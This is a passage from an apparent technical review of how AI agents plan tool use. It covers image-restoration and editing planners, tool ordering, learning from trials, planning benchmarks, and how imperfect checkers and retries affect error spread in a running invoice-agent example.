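Ten options for each of five sub-tasks make 100,000 possible sequences but only 50 single edits, so the planner is trained on scores for single edits to the original image. Sundara Rajan and colleagues argue that many edits barely affect one another, as when one changes the background and another replaces a product. But scoring edits separately leaves error compounding out of the reward. If an early edit blurs the lettering, the training data won't show how well the next tool edits blurred lettering. The planner learns each tool's limits on original images, which may differ from the tool's limits on images that earlier edits have changed.

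The researchers' second simplification is to add up the scores of the steps instead of rating the finished image. This does no further harm because, once each score depends only on its own step, the best choice at every step is the same whether the scores are added or multiplied.

When the system runs, it partly makes up for the gap by trying several options at each step. The planner shortlists its k most promising combinations and tries them all on the current image, which includes any damage from earlier steps. A small checker, trained to imitate GPT-5's ratings, then picks the result that goes on to the next step. The table shows how many of the detailed requirements the finished advertisements met, according to another model, Gemini 3 Pro. All versions used the same plans for 200 editing requests.

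| Choice of tools | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| The editor Qwen-Image-Edit for every step | 61.9% |
| Untrained planner, five candidates per step | 61.6% |
| Trained planner, one candidate | 63.9% |
| Trained planner, three candidates | 71.8% |
| Trained planner, five candidates | 74.0% |

The trained planner's first choice was only 2 points better than using one good editor for everything. Re-ranking five candidates from an untrained planner didn't help. The large gain came from re-ranking the trained planner's candidates, so training seems to have improved the planner's shortlist more than its first choice.

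The planner also added less on simpler edits, because one of its tools already handled nearly all of them well. On GEdit-Bench, a general test of single edits, the system scored 7.60 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for Qwen-Image-Edit alone.

### Predicting what a tool will do

Trying five candidates at every step takes many tool calls, and a planner could make fewer by predicting the results instead. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PreActIR, in *Look Before You Restore* for the image restoration test of Zhu, Gu and colleagues. It has 33 tool options.

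For each candidate tool, a neural network looks at the damaged image and predicts how much of each kind of damage the tool would remove or add, and how close the result would be to the clean original. It also estimates the probabilities of benefit and harm, and how uncertain its predictions are. The planner ranks the candidates by

U = p × S − (1 − p) × ρ

where p is the predicted probability of benefit, ρ is the cost of a rejected call, and S is the predicted improvement minus penalties for side effects, uncertainty and computing cost.

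The planner runs only the top candidate. A separate checker then compares the images before and after, and either keeps the new one or restores the old one (a rollback). In one example with haze and rain, the checker rejected the first haze-removal tool and accepted the second. The system then rechecked the image, found only rain left, and chose a tool to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the predictions without the checker, allowing one choice and no retry. The table compares PreActIR with simpler rules on 160 images. A choice counted as harmful if it made the image worse by any of three measures.

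| How the tool was chosen | Share of possible improvement | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 55.7% |
| Best tool on average | 31.9% | 40.6% |
| Best average tool for the most likely damage | 36.6% | 35.6% |
| Network that predicts only the improvement | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| PreActIR | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 100% | 5.0% |

PreActIR did no better than a simple list of the best tool for each kind of damage. All these methods chose a harmful tool for more than a third of the images, although a harmless one was available for at least 95% of them.

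The network's risk predictions partly separated harmful candidates from harmless ones. Given one of each, it assigned the higher risk to the harmful one 73% of the time. But the predicted risks aren't reliable as probabilities, since about 30% of even the lowest-risk candidates did harm.

The second test brought back the checker and allowed up to four calls per image. PreActIR averaged 1.71 calls per image, of which the checker rejected 0.86, while trial and error averaged 2.97, of which it rejected 2.36. PreActIR's restored images also had a PSNR 0.92 dB higher, partly because trial and error more often ran out of calls before finding an acceptable result.

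However, the researchers gave every planner in this test the true kinds and severity of the damage, which they had worked out using the clean originals. That is like telling the invoice agent which scans are faint. The test shows that predictions can save calls once the planner knows what is wrong with the image, but a deployed planner would have to estimate that itself.

Most of the detail in the predictions also mattered little. Ranking the tools only by how close the result would be to the original took 1.75 calls, almost as few, but left 18.1% of images worse off, compared with 14.4% for the full system. Predicting two steps ahead was no better than predicting one. Some other restoration planners, such as OPERA, instead learn from results how to order and repeat tools.

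### Is the planner or the tool set to blame?

A bad result can mean that the planner chose badly or that none of its tools could have done better. The shortfall is the sum of the two:

ideal − achieved = (ideal − best available) + (best available − achieved)

Better planning can reduce only the second part. If neither of the invoice agent's readers could handle faint scans, a planner could learn to ask a person for help, but it couldn't get a correct reading from either reader.

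Zhang and colleagues measured the second part on the lowest-scoring group of test images. They used the clean originals to find the best choice among 21,385 results, while keeping the average visual quality at the level the system had reached. The best choices averaged 21.74 dB, 1.77 dB higher than the system's own choices at 19.97 dB, which corresponds to roughly a third less squared error.

They then retrained one tool, which sharpens low-resolution images, on 4,000 extra examples. This raised the best attainable average by 0.50 dB, less than the 1.77 dB that better choices could in principle gain. Part of that 1.77 dB may be out of reach, however, because a planner in use never has the clean original to compare with. On low-resolution images, though, the system with the retrained tool beat the best that the old tools could have done, so the tools had been the limit for those images.

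### Learning when to call a tool

The methods so far assume that the planner will use some tool, but it may do better without one. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how two vision-language models learned when to zoom in on part of an image. The tool only crops and enlarges the part the model selects, so it can help only with questions that benefit from a closer look. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.

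At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool, and divided the difference into four parts:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it, and call harm is the reverse. The schema terms count questions where the model could call the tool but doesn't, and its answer still changes in either direction. The tool's description in the prompt, called its schema, may be enough to cause this change. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL had no experience with the tool and answered 48.4% of questions correctly without it but only 42.2% with it.

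Both models improved a lot, but most of the improvement had little to do with the tool. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, which already had experience with the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy without the tool was about the same whether it was trained without the tool (64.4%) or with it (63.6%).

The tool's effect changed mainly because it did less harm. Call gain levelled off in one model and fell in the other. Some of that change is expected, because a model that answers more questions unaided leaves fewer for the tool to correct. Ma and colleagues therefore also followed a fixed set of questions that Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL had answered wrongly without the tool before training. Tool calls led to the right answer on more of these over time, but there was little progress on those the models still couldn't answer unaided.

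Two of the researchers then examined such persistent failures by hand. In 82 of 100 cases where Qwen2.5-VL hadn't called the tool, it should have. In 99 cases where it had called the tool, it selected the wrong part of the image 52 times and selected the right part but answered wrongly 37 times. In the other 10, the detail was still too hard to make out.

The models got better at avoiding harm from the tool, but not at recognising when they needed it for a hard question. The reward may be one reason, since a model can earn it by getting better at reading the whole image. Adding a bonus for tool calls mostly changed how often the models called the tool. The study covers only one tool and two fairly small models, so other tools may give a different result.

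### Reading about a tool and seeing its results

If planners don't know their tools, the obvious remedy is to give them the manual. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried this remedy on 500 tasks in five programs for editing photographs, drawings and 3D scenes. An agent sees a starting image and a target image and has to find the settings that turn the first into the second. It passes if its result closes at least three quarters of the colour difference between the two images and the remaining error is small.

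When the instructions gave the tools and the exact settings, all but the two smallest models passed at least 99% of the tasks by writing the settings as a program. When the instructions named only the tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 passed 19.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13.4%. The researchers then added different kinds of help. The first four rows of the table come from a subset of the tasks, so their starting figures differ slightly from those in the last row.

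| Added help | GPT-6.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of 12 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 17.3% → 16.7% | 12.7% → 14.0% | 5.7% → 4.7% |
| Reference card for each tool | 17.3% → 24.0% | 12.7% → 16.0% | 5.7% → 6.3% |
| Measured effect of each setting on the starting image | 17.3% → 25.3% | 12.7% → 14.0% | 5.7% → 4.3% |
| Measured difference between start and target | 17.3% → 47.3% | 12.7% → 34.0% | 5.7% → 14.9% |
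| Four compulsory attempts, with each result shown | 19.0% → 50.4% | 13.4% → 29.8% | 5.6% → 8.2% |

The manual didn't help, and the cards gave only GPT-6.1 a clear, modest gain. Even measurements of each setting's effect on the particular image, similar to PreActIR's predictions but exact, helped only GPT-6.1. The models did much better when they had exact information about how the image differed from the target, or when they had to look at their own results and try again. The normal rules also let them do this, with up to four attempts, but GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 stopped after the first in at least 99.8% of runs.

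This is consistent with the gains from ToolMem's notes. The editing programs work correctly and the agent already has the right tools, so it has to work out how much of each to apply. ToolMem's planner had to choose between tools of uneven quality, where a record of past results is more useful. But Yang and colleagues show that information about tools does little to help a planner that can't read its input well. PreActIR's best results likewise came from a test that supplied a description of the damage.

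*GoldiBench* also gives a reason for caution about training on judged outcomes. It tested an earlier benchmark's judging method, in which a model rates an edit without seeing the correct result. The method passed 55% of edits at half the correct strength and 58% at triple the correct strength, compared with 84% of correct edits. A planner trained on such ratings would learn little about how strongly to apply a tool. The risk is probably smaller for the advertisements, since a missing slogan is easier to spot than slightly weak contrast, and people who compared the finished advertisements also preferred the trained system's work.

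### When a tool changes

What a planner has learned can go out of date. Suppose the invoice agent's notes cover 200 past readings, of which 90% were right, and an update then lowers the text reader's accuracy to 82%. After 50 more readings, the average in the notes would be about

(200 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.82) / 250 = 0.884

which still looks close to 90%. Counting only the last 50 readings would remove the old data, but the average of 50 readings typically varies by about 5 percentage points through chance alone. It takes about 90 readings before an 8-point drop is twice as large as this chance variation. Someone also has to check those readings, because a silent error doesn't lower the average until somebody finds it.

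ExpG discards old records, as well as those from any period followed by three worse ones. That should help when a tool gets worse, but Wang and colleagues report gains on standard benchmarks, not on tools updated partway through.

Improvements can be even harder to detect. If the planner stops sending faint scans to the first reader, it gets no new results on them from that reader, so it can't detect whether an update has fixed the problem. It would have to send the reader an occasional faint scan as a test.

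A trained planner is harder to correct than a written note, which developers can delete as soon as a tool's version changes. PreActIR's network has a learned code for each of its 33 tool options, and an updated tool keeps its old code until someone retrains the network on new before-and-after images. The checker may reject some bad results in the meantime, but it also learned from the old version of the tool.

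### New tasks and new tools

What a planner learns about its tools' limits seems to carry over to new tasks more easily than to new tools. The planner that Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained on advertisements also did slightly better than earlier systems at editing ordinary photographs, but it was using the same tools.

ToolMem and ExpG keep separate notes for each tool, so a new tool starts with none. For one of the three benchmarks, Wang and colleagues left out test tasks whose tools appear in no other task, so ExpG's results there don't cover unfamiliar tools.

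A planner may not need many examples. In a test on frequently used tools, ExpG's success rate was 77.3% with no past calls per tool, 82.3% with three and 86.7% with nine. More calls beyond that brought no steady gain. ExpG gives no advice after a single call, because one result could easily be misleading. It sometimes fails in situations unlike those in its records.

In their survey of data-analysis agents, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the lack of experience transfer among four open reliability problems. A repair often depends on details such as the layout of one spreadsheet, so an agent can't simply reuse it on another. They suggest that agents extract the general lesson from each repair. For the invoice agent, the lesson might be that text readers tend to misread faint scans. The planner could use that as a reasonable first guess about a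 new reader and correct it after a few checked results.

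## Can a planner learn the right order of operations?

The invoice agent has little choice about the order of its steps, since it can't convert a total before it has read one. When two steps can run in either order, the order sometimes makes no difference. A 2% discount and a currency conversion are both multiplications, so the payment is 1,875.72 dollars whichever comes first. The order does matter for a €50 credit. If the agent subtracts it from the €1,740.00 and then converts, it pays 1,859 dollars. If it converts first and then subtracts 50, it pays 1,864 dollars, and no tool reports an error.

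Two operations f and g commute if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every input x. When two tools don't commute, swapping their order can change how reliable each one is, an effect the product rule doesn't include.

The most direct evidence on whether planners can learn the right order comes from image restoration.

### Rain, haze and enlargement

Zhu, Gu and colleagues, who built the restoration system AgenticIR, give two examples. In a photograph with haze and noise, a haze-removal tool failed when it ran first because the noise interfered with it. In another, a rain-removal tool could remove the streaks at the original size, but not after a different tool had enlarged the image and the streaks.

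The 160-image trials introduced earlier covered eight pairs of defects, with 20 images for each pair. The table shows the failure rates in both orders for five of the pairs.

| Defects | First order tried | Failures | Reverse order: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, low resolution | Remove rain, then enlarge | Rain 26%, resolution 2% | Rain 63%, resolution 0% |
| Out-of-focus blur, compression marks | Remove marks, then sharpen | Blur 10%, marks 31% | Blur 8%, marks 48% |
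| Rain, haze | Remove rain, then haze | Rain 5%, haze 37% | Rain 25%, haze 24% |
| Darkness, noise | Remove noise, then brighten | Darkness 22%, noise 43% | Darkness 28%, noise 42% |
| Noise, compression marks | Remove noise, then marks | Noise 38%, marks 13% | Noise 38%, marks 14% |

For images with both rain and low resolution, removing the rain before enlarging the image roughly doubled end-to-end success. When enlargement came first, it never failed, but rain removal succeeded in only 37% of cases, so both repairs succeeded in 37%. When rain removal came first, both succeeded in 72% to 74% of cases, depending on how often the two repairs failed on the same image.

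The order made the most difference for rain and haze, where the average failure rate of the two repairs differed by 18 percentage points between the orders. The difference was 8 points for blur and compression marks, 2 or 3 points for five other pairs, and zero for noise and compression marks. With 20 images per pair, a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. For rain and haze, the order mostly determined which of the two defects remained.

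### From guessing to a record of trials

AgenticIR used GPT-4 as its planner, and at first GPT-4's choice of order seemed arbitrary. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues asked it whether to remove motion blur or compression marks first, its answer changed if they listed the two tasks in the opposite order.

They then gave GPT-4 the failure rates from the trials, had it summarise them as guidelines, and included the guidelines in later requests. To test consistency, they asked for the order of each set of tasks 60 times and shuffled the list each time. With the guidelines, the listing order no longer affected the answer for any of the 12 pairs of defects they tested.

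A consistent answer can still be wrong, so they also compared the planned order with a shuffled one on the test images. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

| Test images | Planned order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Two defects, pairs from the trials | 21.14 | 20.79 |
| Two defects, new pairs | 21.14 | 20.32 |
| Three defects, new combinations | 18.78 | 18.49 |

The gains correspond to roughly 6% to 17% less squared error. The largest gain was on new pairs, so the guidelines were useful beyond the cases they came from. Zhu, Gu and colleagues also used five other quality measures. The planned order did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all six measures. The exceptions were MANIQA on the new pairs and MUSIQ on images with three defects. Both measures are neural networks that rate how good an image looks without comparing it with the original.

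Some individual results go against the averages. The planned order raised PSNR from 16.35 to 19.00 for rain and haze, but lowered it from 21.59 to 20.42 for rain and low resolution, the combination where the trials had most clearly favoured one order. All five other measures improved for that combination, so the right order can depend on the measure.

*EvoIR-Agent* (2026) takes this into account by asking whether the user wants an image that is faithful to the original or one that looks good. It first chooses tools for that goal, then an order for those tools. This also shortens the search. With three defects and four tools for each, there are 4³ × 3! = 384 combinations of tools and orders, but only six orders once the tools are fixed.

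GPT-4's guidelines were also vague enough to support opposite plans. Under them, "artifacts" should be removed before the image is enhanced. For an image with haze and noise, GPT-4 treated noise as an artifact and removed it first. For an image with noise and two kinds of blur, it treated noise removal as an enhancement and left it until last. On those images, the shuffled order scored better on all three measures that don't use the original image, including MUSIQ (33.63 compared with 28.96).

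One way to prevent such shifts is to set the order without the language model. *Compression as an Action* (2026) builds a fixed priority list from the lessons of earlier restoration trials. Its software detects the defects, selects the matching tasks and sorts them by priority, so the same defects always lead to the same initial order.

But a fixed list can't handle exceptions that depend on the individual image. For one of AgenticIR's test images, the guidelines recommended sharpening before enlarging. The blur was so slight that the enlargement tool could have removed it on its own, and sharpening first smoothed away too much detail.

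AgenticIR has two mechanisms for such cases, reflection and rollback. In reflection, a model checks after each tool whether the defect is gone. In rollback, the agent returns to an earlier image and tries a different order. Without reflection, results were worse in all three test groups. Scores fell on MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA (a similar rating network) and rose on LPIPS, where lower is better because it measures how different an image looks from the original.

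Rollback had more mixed results. Zhu, Gu and colleagues measured its effect only in the 20% of cases where the agent used it. It improved most scores, but on pairs of defects from the trials, it worsened LPIPS from 0.307 to 0.325 and CLIP-IQA from 0.448 to 0.416. On new pairs, it made almost no difference to CLIP-IQA. A likely reason is that the agent rolls back when its checker finds a defect, and the checker's results may not match these scores.

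### Trying all 340 plans

AgenticIR gives each defect one repair step, so its planner has only the order to decide. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tested whether that rule excludes good plans. They took 15 clean photographs and damaged each in eight ways, using combinations of noise, rain, haze and blur. For each of the resulting 120 images, they tried every plan of up to four steps with four tools:

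4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ = 340 plans

A plan counted as high-performing if it ranked in the top 10% on at least three of five quality measures, including at least one that uses the original image and one that doesn't. About 12 plans per image qualified. Of these plans, 60.0% included a tool for a defect the image didn't have, and 77.6% used some tool more than once.

Both features are common among the 340 plans, which makes these figures less surprising. Only 64 plans avoid repeating a tool, so 81% contain a repeat. For an image with two defects, only 30 plans use only the two matching tools. Averaged over the test images, about 85% of plans include an unneeded tool. The high-performing plans therefore used unneeded tools considerably less often than plans picked at random, and repeated tools slightly less often.

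Still, a planner allowed to use each tool only once would miss more than three quarters of the high-performing plans. Repetition itself also seems to help. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues removed the repeats from the high-performing plans that had them, the average rank worsened from 54.0 to 65.3 out of 340.

The evidence for using unneeded tools is weaker. On 66.3% of the images, the best plan with an unneeded tool ranked higher than the best plan that matched the defects. But many more plans include an unneeded tool than match the defects, which gives them more chances to include the best one.

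### Training on the finished image

OPERA is also the name of the planner that Zhu, Xie and colleagues then trained. It looks at the damaged image once and writes a complete plan, which may include any of 16 tools, any number of times. *Restore-R1* (2025) states the general problem as finding the sequence of tools

f_k ∘ f_{k−1} ∘ … ∘ f₀

whose output is closest to the clean image. People can't supply the right answers for training, because even experts have no single correct plan for a given image, so OPERA learns by reinforcement learning.

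For each training image, the planner writes eight plans. The software runs all of them and gives each a reward

R = R_q × R_d × R_f × R_c

where R_q is the quality of the finished image on five measures, R_d is how accurately the planner named the defects, and R_f is 1 if the plan has the right format and 0 otherwise. R_c is 1 if another language model judges the plan to be consistent with the planner's reasoning, and 0 if not. Training makes a plan more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight, and less likely if it is below.

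OPERA's reward depends on the finished image, so an early step can earn credit for helping a later tool even if it makes the image look worse at first. During training, each tool works on the output of the tools before it. This is an advantage over the advertisement planner in the previous section, which learned from single edits to original images.

The planner developed some clear habits:

- It removed noise first in 89.5% of noisy images.
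- It removed rain before haze in 75.1% of images that had both.
- It often repeated blur removal (97.3%) but seldom noise removal (18.7%).
- It used on average 2.8 tools for one defect, 3.8 for two and 4.4 for three.

The first two habits largely match the results of AgenticIR's trials, although the planner didn't receive those results. Putting noise removal first also contradicts GPT-4's plan for the images with noise and two kinds of blur.

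With its tools unchanged, OPERA reached a PSNR of 20.75 on AgenticIR's images with three defects, compared with 18.82 for AgenticIR, even though OPERA used only a subset of AgenticIR's tools. But the two systems also differ in which tools they pick and how often they repeat them, and no experiment isolates the effect of order.

Much of the benefit of training may also come from learning what scores well on the quality measures. Zhu, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same tools and instructions without any training. On images with three defects, its PSNR was 20.17, close to OPERA's 20.27 in the same comparison. The gap was larger on MUSIQ, which was part of OPERA's reward, with GPT-5.4 scoring 36.22 and OPERA 50.62. When they trained a version of OPERA with only MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA as its reward, its MUSIQ score rose to 61.73 and its PSNR fell to 19.83.

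### Retraining the tools together

Zhu, Xie and colleagues argue that learning the order is not enough. Each tool was trained on images with one kind of damage, but in a pipeline it receives images that other tools have already changed. They argue that without coordinated training, no single order can work well across many combinations of damage. AgenticIR's trials are consistent with this, since haze remained in 37% of cases even with the better order for rain and haze.

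They therefore trained the tools as well. The planner writes a plan, and the tools run in that order:

x₀ = damaged image, x_k = M_k(x_{k−1}), result = x_K

where M_k is the tool at step k. The training software compares only the final result with the clean original, then works backwards through the whole sequence to adjust every tool. If the first tool leaves traces that confuse the third, the error in the final image changes the first tool too.

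This raised PSNR on images with three defects from 20.75 to 23.04, or about 41% less squared error. In a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, PSNR rose less, from 20.27 to 21.85. Even that smaller gain is about twice the largest average gain from AgenticIR's planned order.

Part of the gain could come from practice with the kind of artificial damage used in the test, but two results suggest that the tools also got better at working in sequence. On real photographs of rain, joint training raised PSNR from 25.85 to 30.93. On images with only the one defect each tool was designed for, the retrained tools scored slightly lower than the originals (28.50 compared with 28.62), so they had not improved at their original tasks.

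The retrained tools also did less harm to undamaged images. Zhu, Xie and colleagues applied each tool to 100 such images and compared the output with the input. The original tools had a PSNR of 40.80 and the retrained ones 48.11, which means the retrained tools changed the images less. This matters for error compounding because a planner that calls an unneeded tool does less damage, even though its choices are no better.

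The CLIP-IQA score, which was part of the training objective, almost doubled on images with three defects, from 0.37 to 0.72, but the MANIQA score, which was not part of the objective, fell in all three test groups. The tools may partly have learned to raise the scores they were trained on rather than to improve the images.

Joint training also requires access to the internals of every tool. Developers can have that access in an image pipeline, but the developer of an invoice agent can't retrain a bank's payment system or someone else's search engine. Memory also limits the length of the sequence, since each extra tool added 5 to 6 gigabytes. Zhu, Xie and colleagues estimate that their hardware could handle 12 to 14 tools in a row.

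### Learning from simulated tools

Collecting training data about order takes many tool runs. Suppose an image has five defects and there is one tool for each. To find the best next step every time, the software has to try all five tools, then the remaining four, then three, and so on, for a total of 15 runs on one image.

*DiTTo* (Choi and Oh, 2026) replaces most of these runs with a simulation. One neural network predicts how good the image would be after each possible next step. Another then imitates the chosen step by removing one defect and leaving the rest. Five simulated steps are enough for the five defects. Like PreActIR, Zhang and colleagues' system from the previous section, DiTTo predicts what tools will do, but it uses the predictions to train the planner rather than to guide each run.

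The planner, a vision-language model, first learns to copy the simulated sequences. Real tools behave differently from the simulation, so a second stage corrects the planner with a small set of real runs. The planner gets pairs of plans and learns to prefer the better one. Two plans for the same image often differ only in the order of two steps, so comparing their full texts gives a weak signal about order. Choi and Oh therefore score three parts of each plan separately: which defects it names, in what order it treats them, and whether its tool calls have a valid format.

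| Training of the planner | MUSIQ |
|---|---|
| Preference training on full plans | 67.21 |
| Separate scoring, all three parts | 69.40 |
| Without the part about order | 66.17 |
| Without the part about defects | 65.21 |
| Without the part about format | 68.65 |

Leaving the order out of training lowered performance by 3.2 points, and leaving out the defects lowered it by 4.2. Training on order therefore helped, but recognising the defects mattered at least as much, which is consistent with the finding that planners perform poorly when they can't read their input.

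DiTTo's results were mixed compared with those of JarvisIR, an earlier trained agent with the same tools. DiTTo had better MANIQA scores for every number of defects, but its MUSIQ score was practically the same with two or four defects and lower with three or five. None of the reported measures compare the restored image with the undamaged original, so they don't show whether DiTTo restored what was there.

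Its clearer advantage is speed. Adapting the planner to a new set of tools took about 60 hours, compared with an estimated 907 for JarvisIR. An agent whose tools change often could therefore relearn their order faster.

However, the simulation always picks the step that gives the best-looking image immediately, so its training sequences may leave out orders in which a worse-looking image early on leads to a better final one.

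### Whole plans or one step at a time

Zhu, Xie and colleagues chose to plan the whole sequence at once to avoid this kind of short-sightedness. In AgenticIR's trials with rain and low resolution, enlargement almost never failed, whereas rain removal failed in 26% of cases even when it came first. A planner that always chose the step most likely to succeed would enlarge the image first and then fail to remove the rain in 63% of cases.

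But a step-by-step planner can learn to look ahead. In *PrismRestore*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one that looks at the current image before each step. The reward for a step includes the quality of the finished image and any improvements made by later steps, so the planner can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. They compared it with a greedy search, which tries the available tools at each step and keeps the best immediate result.

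| Planner, on images with two defects | PSNR | Tool calls per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.61 | 3.46 | 3.05 |
| Greedy search | 20.82 | 29.65 | 38.96 |
| Trained step-by-step planner | 21.19 | 3.26 | 4.67 |

The trained planner did slightly better with about a ninth of the calls. If a step lowers the estimated quality of the image, the system also discards that step and stops, a safeguard that a whole plan lacks.

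On AgenticIR's test images, neither style is clearly better. OPERA without retrained tools averaged a PSNR of 21.78 across the three groups in its main results and 21.01 in the separate experiment. PrismRestore averaged 21.14, and TIR-Agent, another trained step-by-step planner, averaged 21.47. These systems also use different tools, so a fair test would need two planners with the same tools, base model and reward, only one of which receives the intermediate images.

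Outside image restoration, the best evidence comes from *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where twelve models did worse at writing complete plans than at choosing the next one to three tool calls. Sun, Wang and colleagues also added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. The table gives the share of correct plans without and with these extra tools.

| Model | Complete plan | Next calls |
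|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% → 55.4% | 85.3% → 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% → 67.0% | 86.7% → 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% → 69.9% | 80.0% → 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% → 21.4% | 73.3% → 69.6% |

GPT-5's complete plans fell by 22.0 percentage points (before rounding), by far the largest drop. The average fall across all twelve models was about 6 points for complete plans and 1 point for the next calls.

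Some of this difference is compounding, because each extra choice in a complete plan is another chance to pick an irrelevant tool. For GPT-5, the extra tools cut the success rate on the next calls to 92% of its former level. Over four such decisions, the rate would fall to 0.92⁴, or about 72%, of its former level, which matches the drop for GPT-5's complete plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need about 14 decisions to explain its drop the same way, so plan length probably isn't the only cause.

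The step-by-step tasks were also easier because each began from a partial run that somebody had already prepared. A planner working alone would have to continue from the results of its own earlier choices.

The benchmark also offers some support for OPERA's position. The five models that wrote the best complete plans made logic errors, such as putting steps in an impossible order, less often when writing those plans than when choosing the next call. GPT-5's error rate was 6.3% for complete plans and 16.3% for next calls. Most of the weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Strong planners may therefore benefit from working out the whole sequence at once, although the two sets of tasks differed.

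Someone can also review a whole plan before any tool runs. A critique based on the benchmark's error categories raised the share of correct complete plans by one open model, InternVL3.5-241B, from 22% to 60%. The same kind of critique raised its accuracy in choosing the next calls only from 79.3% to 81.3%, and asking the model to review its own choice lowered that accuracy to 72.0%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues then tested whether planning ahead helps when agents actually run their tools. Three models worked on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated set of software tools, and 200 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The ToolSandbox score measures how closely a run matches the expected one, and the τ²-bench score is the average reward.

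| Test and model | No plan | Plan first | Plan revised after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Writing a plan first helped in five of the six cases, and revising it after a critique helped in all six. The critique came from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, so an agent that criticises its own plans might gain less.

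These results favour combining the two styles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one combination in which the planner writes a rough plan for the whole task, then chooses the calls within each part step by step. For the invoice agent, the rough plan would put the credit before the conversion. If the text reader returned an unclear total, the agent could call a second reader without rewriting the rest of the plan.

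### Search, code and databases

How much of this applies to other tools depends on whether a wrong order raises an error or fails silently. In programming, it often raises an error, because a test can't run on a file that doesn't exist yet. The agent finds out immediately, so it has less need for a record of past orders.

Search and database tasks are more like image restoration, because the order of operations can change the result. A company might ask an agent for the unpaid invoices among its ten largest, or for its ten largest unpaid invoices. For the first request, the agent must sort all invoices by size, keep the top ten and then remove the paid ones. For the second, it must remove the paid ones before keeping the top ten. Either order returns a plausible list, even when it is the wrong order for the request. Similarly, a search agent that keeps only the first ten results before filtering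 them by date loses a relevant page in eleventh place.

In these examples, though, careful reasoning about the request can settle the order, but nobody could have predicted without testing that rain removal fails on 63% of enlarged images, because that depends on how the particular tools behave. Learning from trials should therefore help most with chains of trained models that behave unpredictably, such as a scan cleaner, a text reader and a translator. For exact tools such as calculators and databases, a clear specification would probably help more.

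The specific habits won't carry over either. Running a blur-removal tool twice can remove blur that the first pass left behind, but running a calculator twice on the same numbers just gives the same answer. There would also be far more plans to search. Four image tools allow only 340 plans of up to four steps, while 20 tools and eight steps allow 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, before counting the planner's choice of search queries. The image researchers could also compare their results with clean originals, but most search questions have no such reference. Zhu, Gu and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with more varied tools.

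Finally, the trials need tools whose effects the agent can undo, which rules out real payments. Developers would have to run payment trials on a copy of the payment system, using old invoices whose correct amounts they already know.

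## Which checks and retries stop an error from spreading?

Suppose the invoice agent gains a checker, a second program that compares each reading of the total with the scan and accepts or rejects it. The text reader is right 90% of the time. The checker rejects 80% of wrong readings, but also 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 readings, it accepts 855 right ones and 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other 125. The share of accepted readings that are right is

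855 / (855 + 20) = 97.7%

If the agent rereads each rejected invoice until the checker accepts, and each new reading independently has a 90% chance of being right, 97.7% of the totals are right in the end. This takes an average of 1.14 readings per invoice and raises end-to-end success from 86.4% to 93.8%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a mathematical study of imperfect checkers, sets up the general case. Let p be the chance that a result is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted result is then right with probability

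τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

p can differ from task to task, which changes what retries achieve. Suppose the text reader always misreads the same 10% of invoices and always gets the others right. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but p is 0 for the misread invoices. Each retry on one of these produces the same wrong total, which the checker has another 20% chance of accepting. With unlimited retries, the checker eventually accepts every wrong total, and accuracy is back to 90%.

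| Readings allowed | Wrong totals accepted, random errors | Wrong totals accepted, systematic errors | No accepted reading, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 2.3% | 10.0% | 0% |

When errors are systematic, it is safer to stop after one or two readings and pass the unresolved invoices to a person. The table also assumes that the checker's verdict on the same total varies by chance, and if it doesn't, a retry changes nothing.

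*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern in programming, with human-written tests as the checker. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. Further attempts at the hard tasks increasingly produced programs that passed the tests but contained bugs. When the researchers assigned a penalty to such programs, extra attempts soon did more harm than good.

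### A different tool or better evidence

A systematic error calls for a different tool or independent evidence. Suppose the agent sends each rejected invoice to the slower reader, which is right 85% of the time, and uses that reading without another check. The totals are then right in

0.855 + 0.125 × 0.85 = 96.1%

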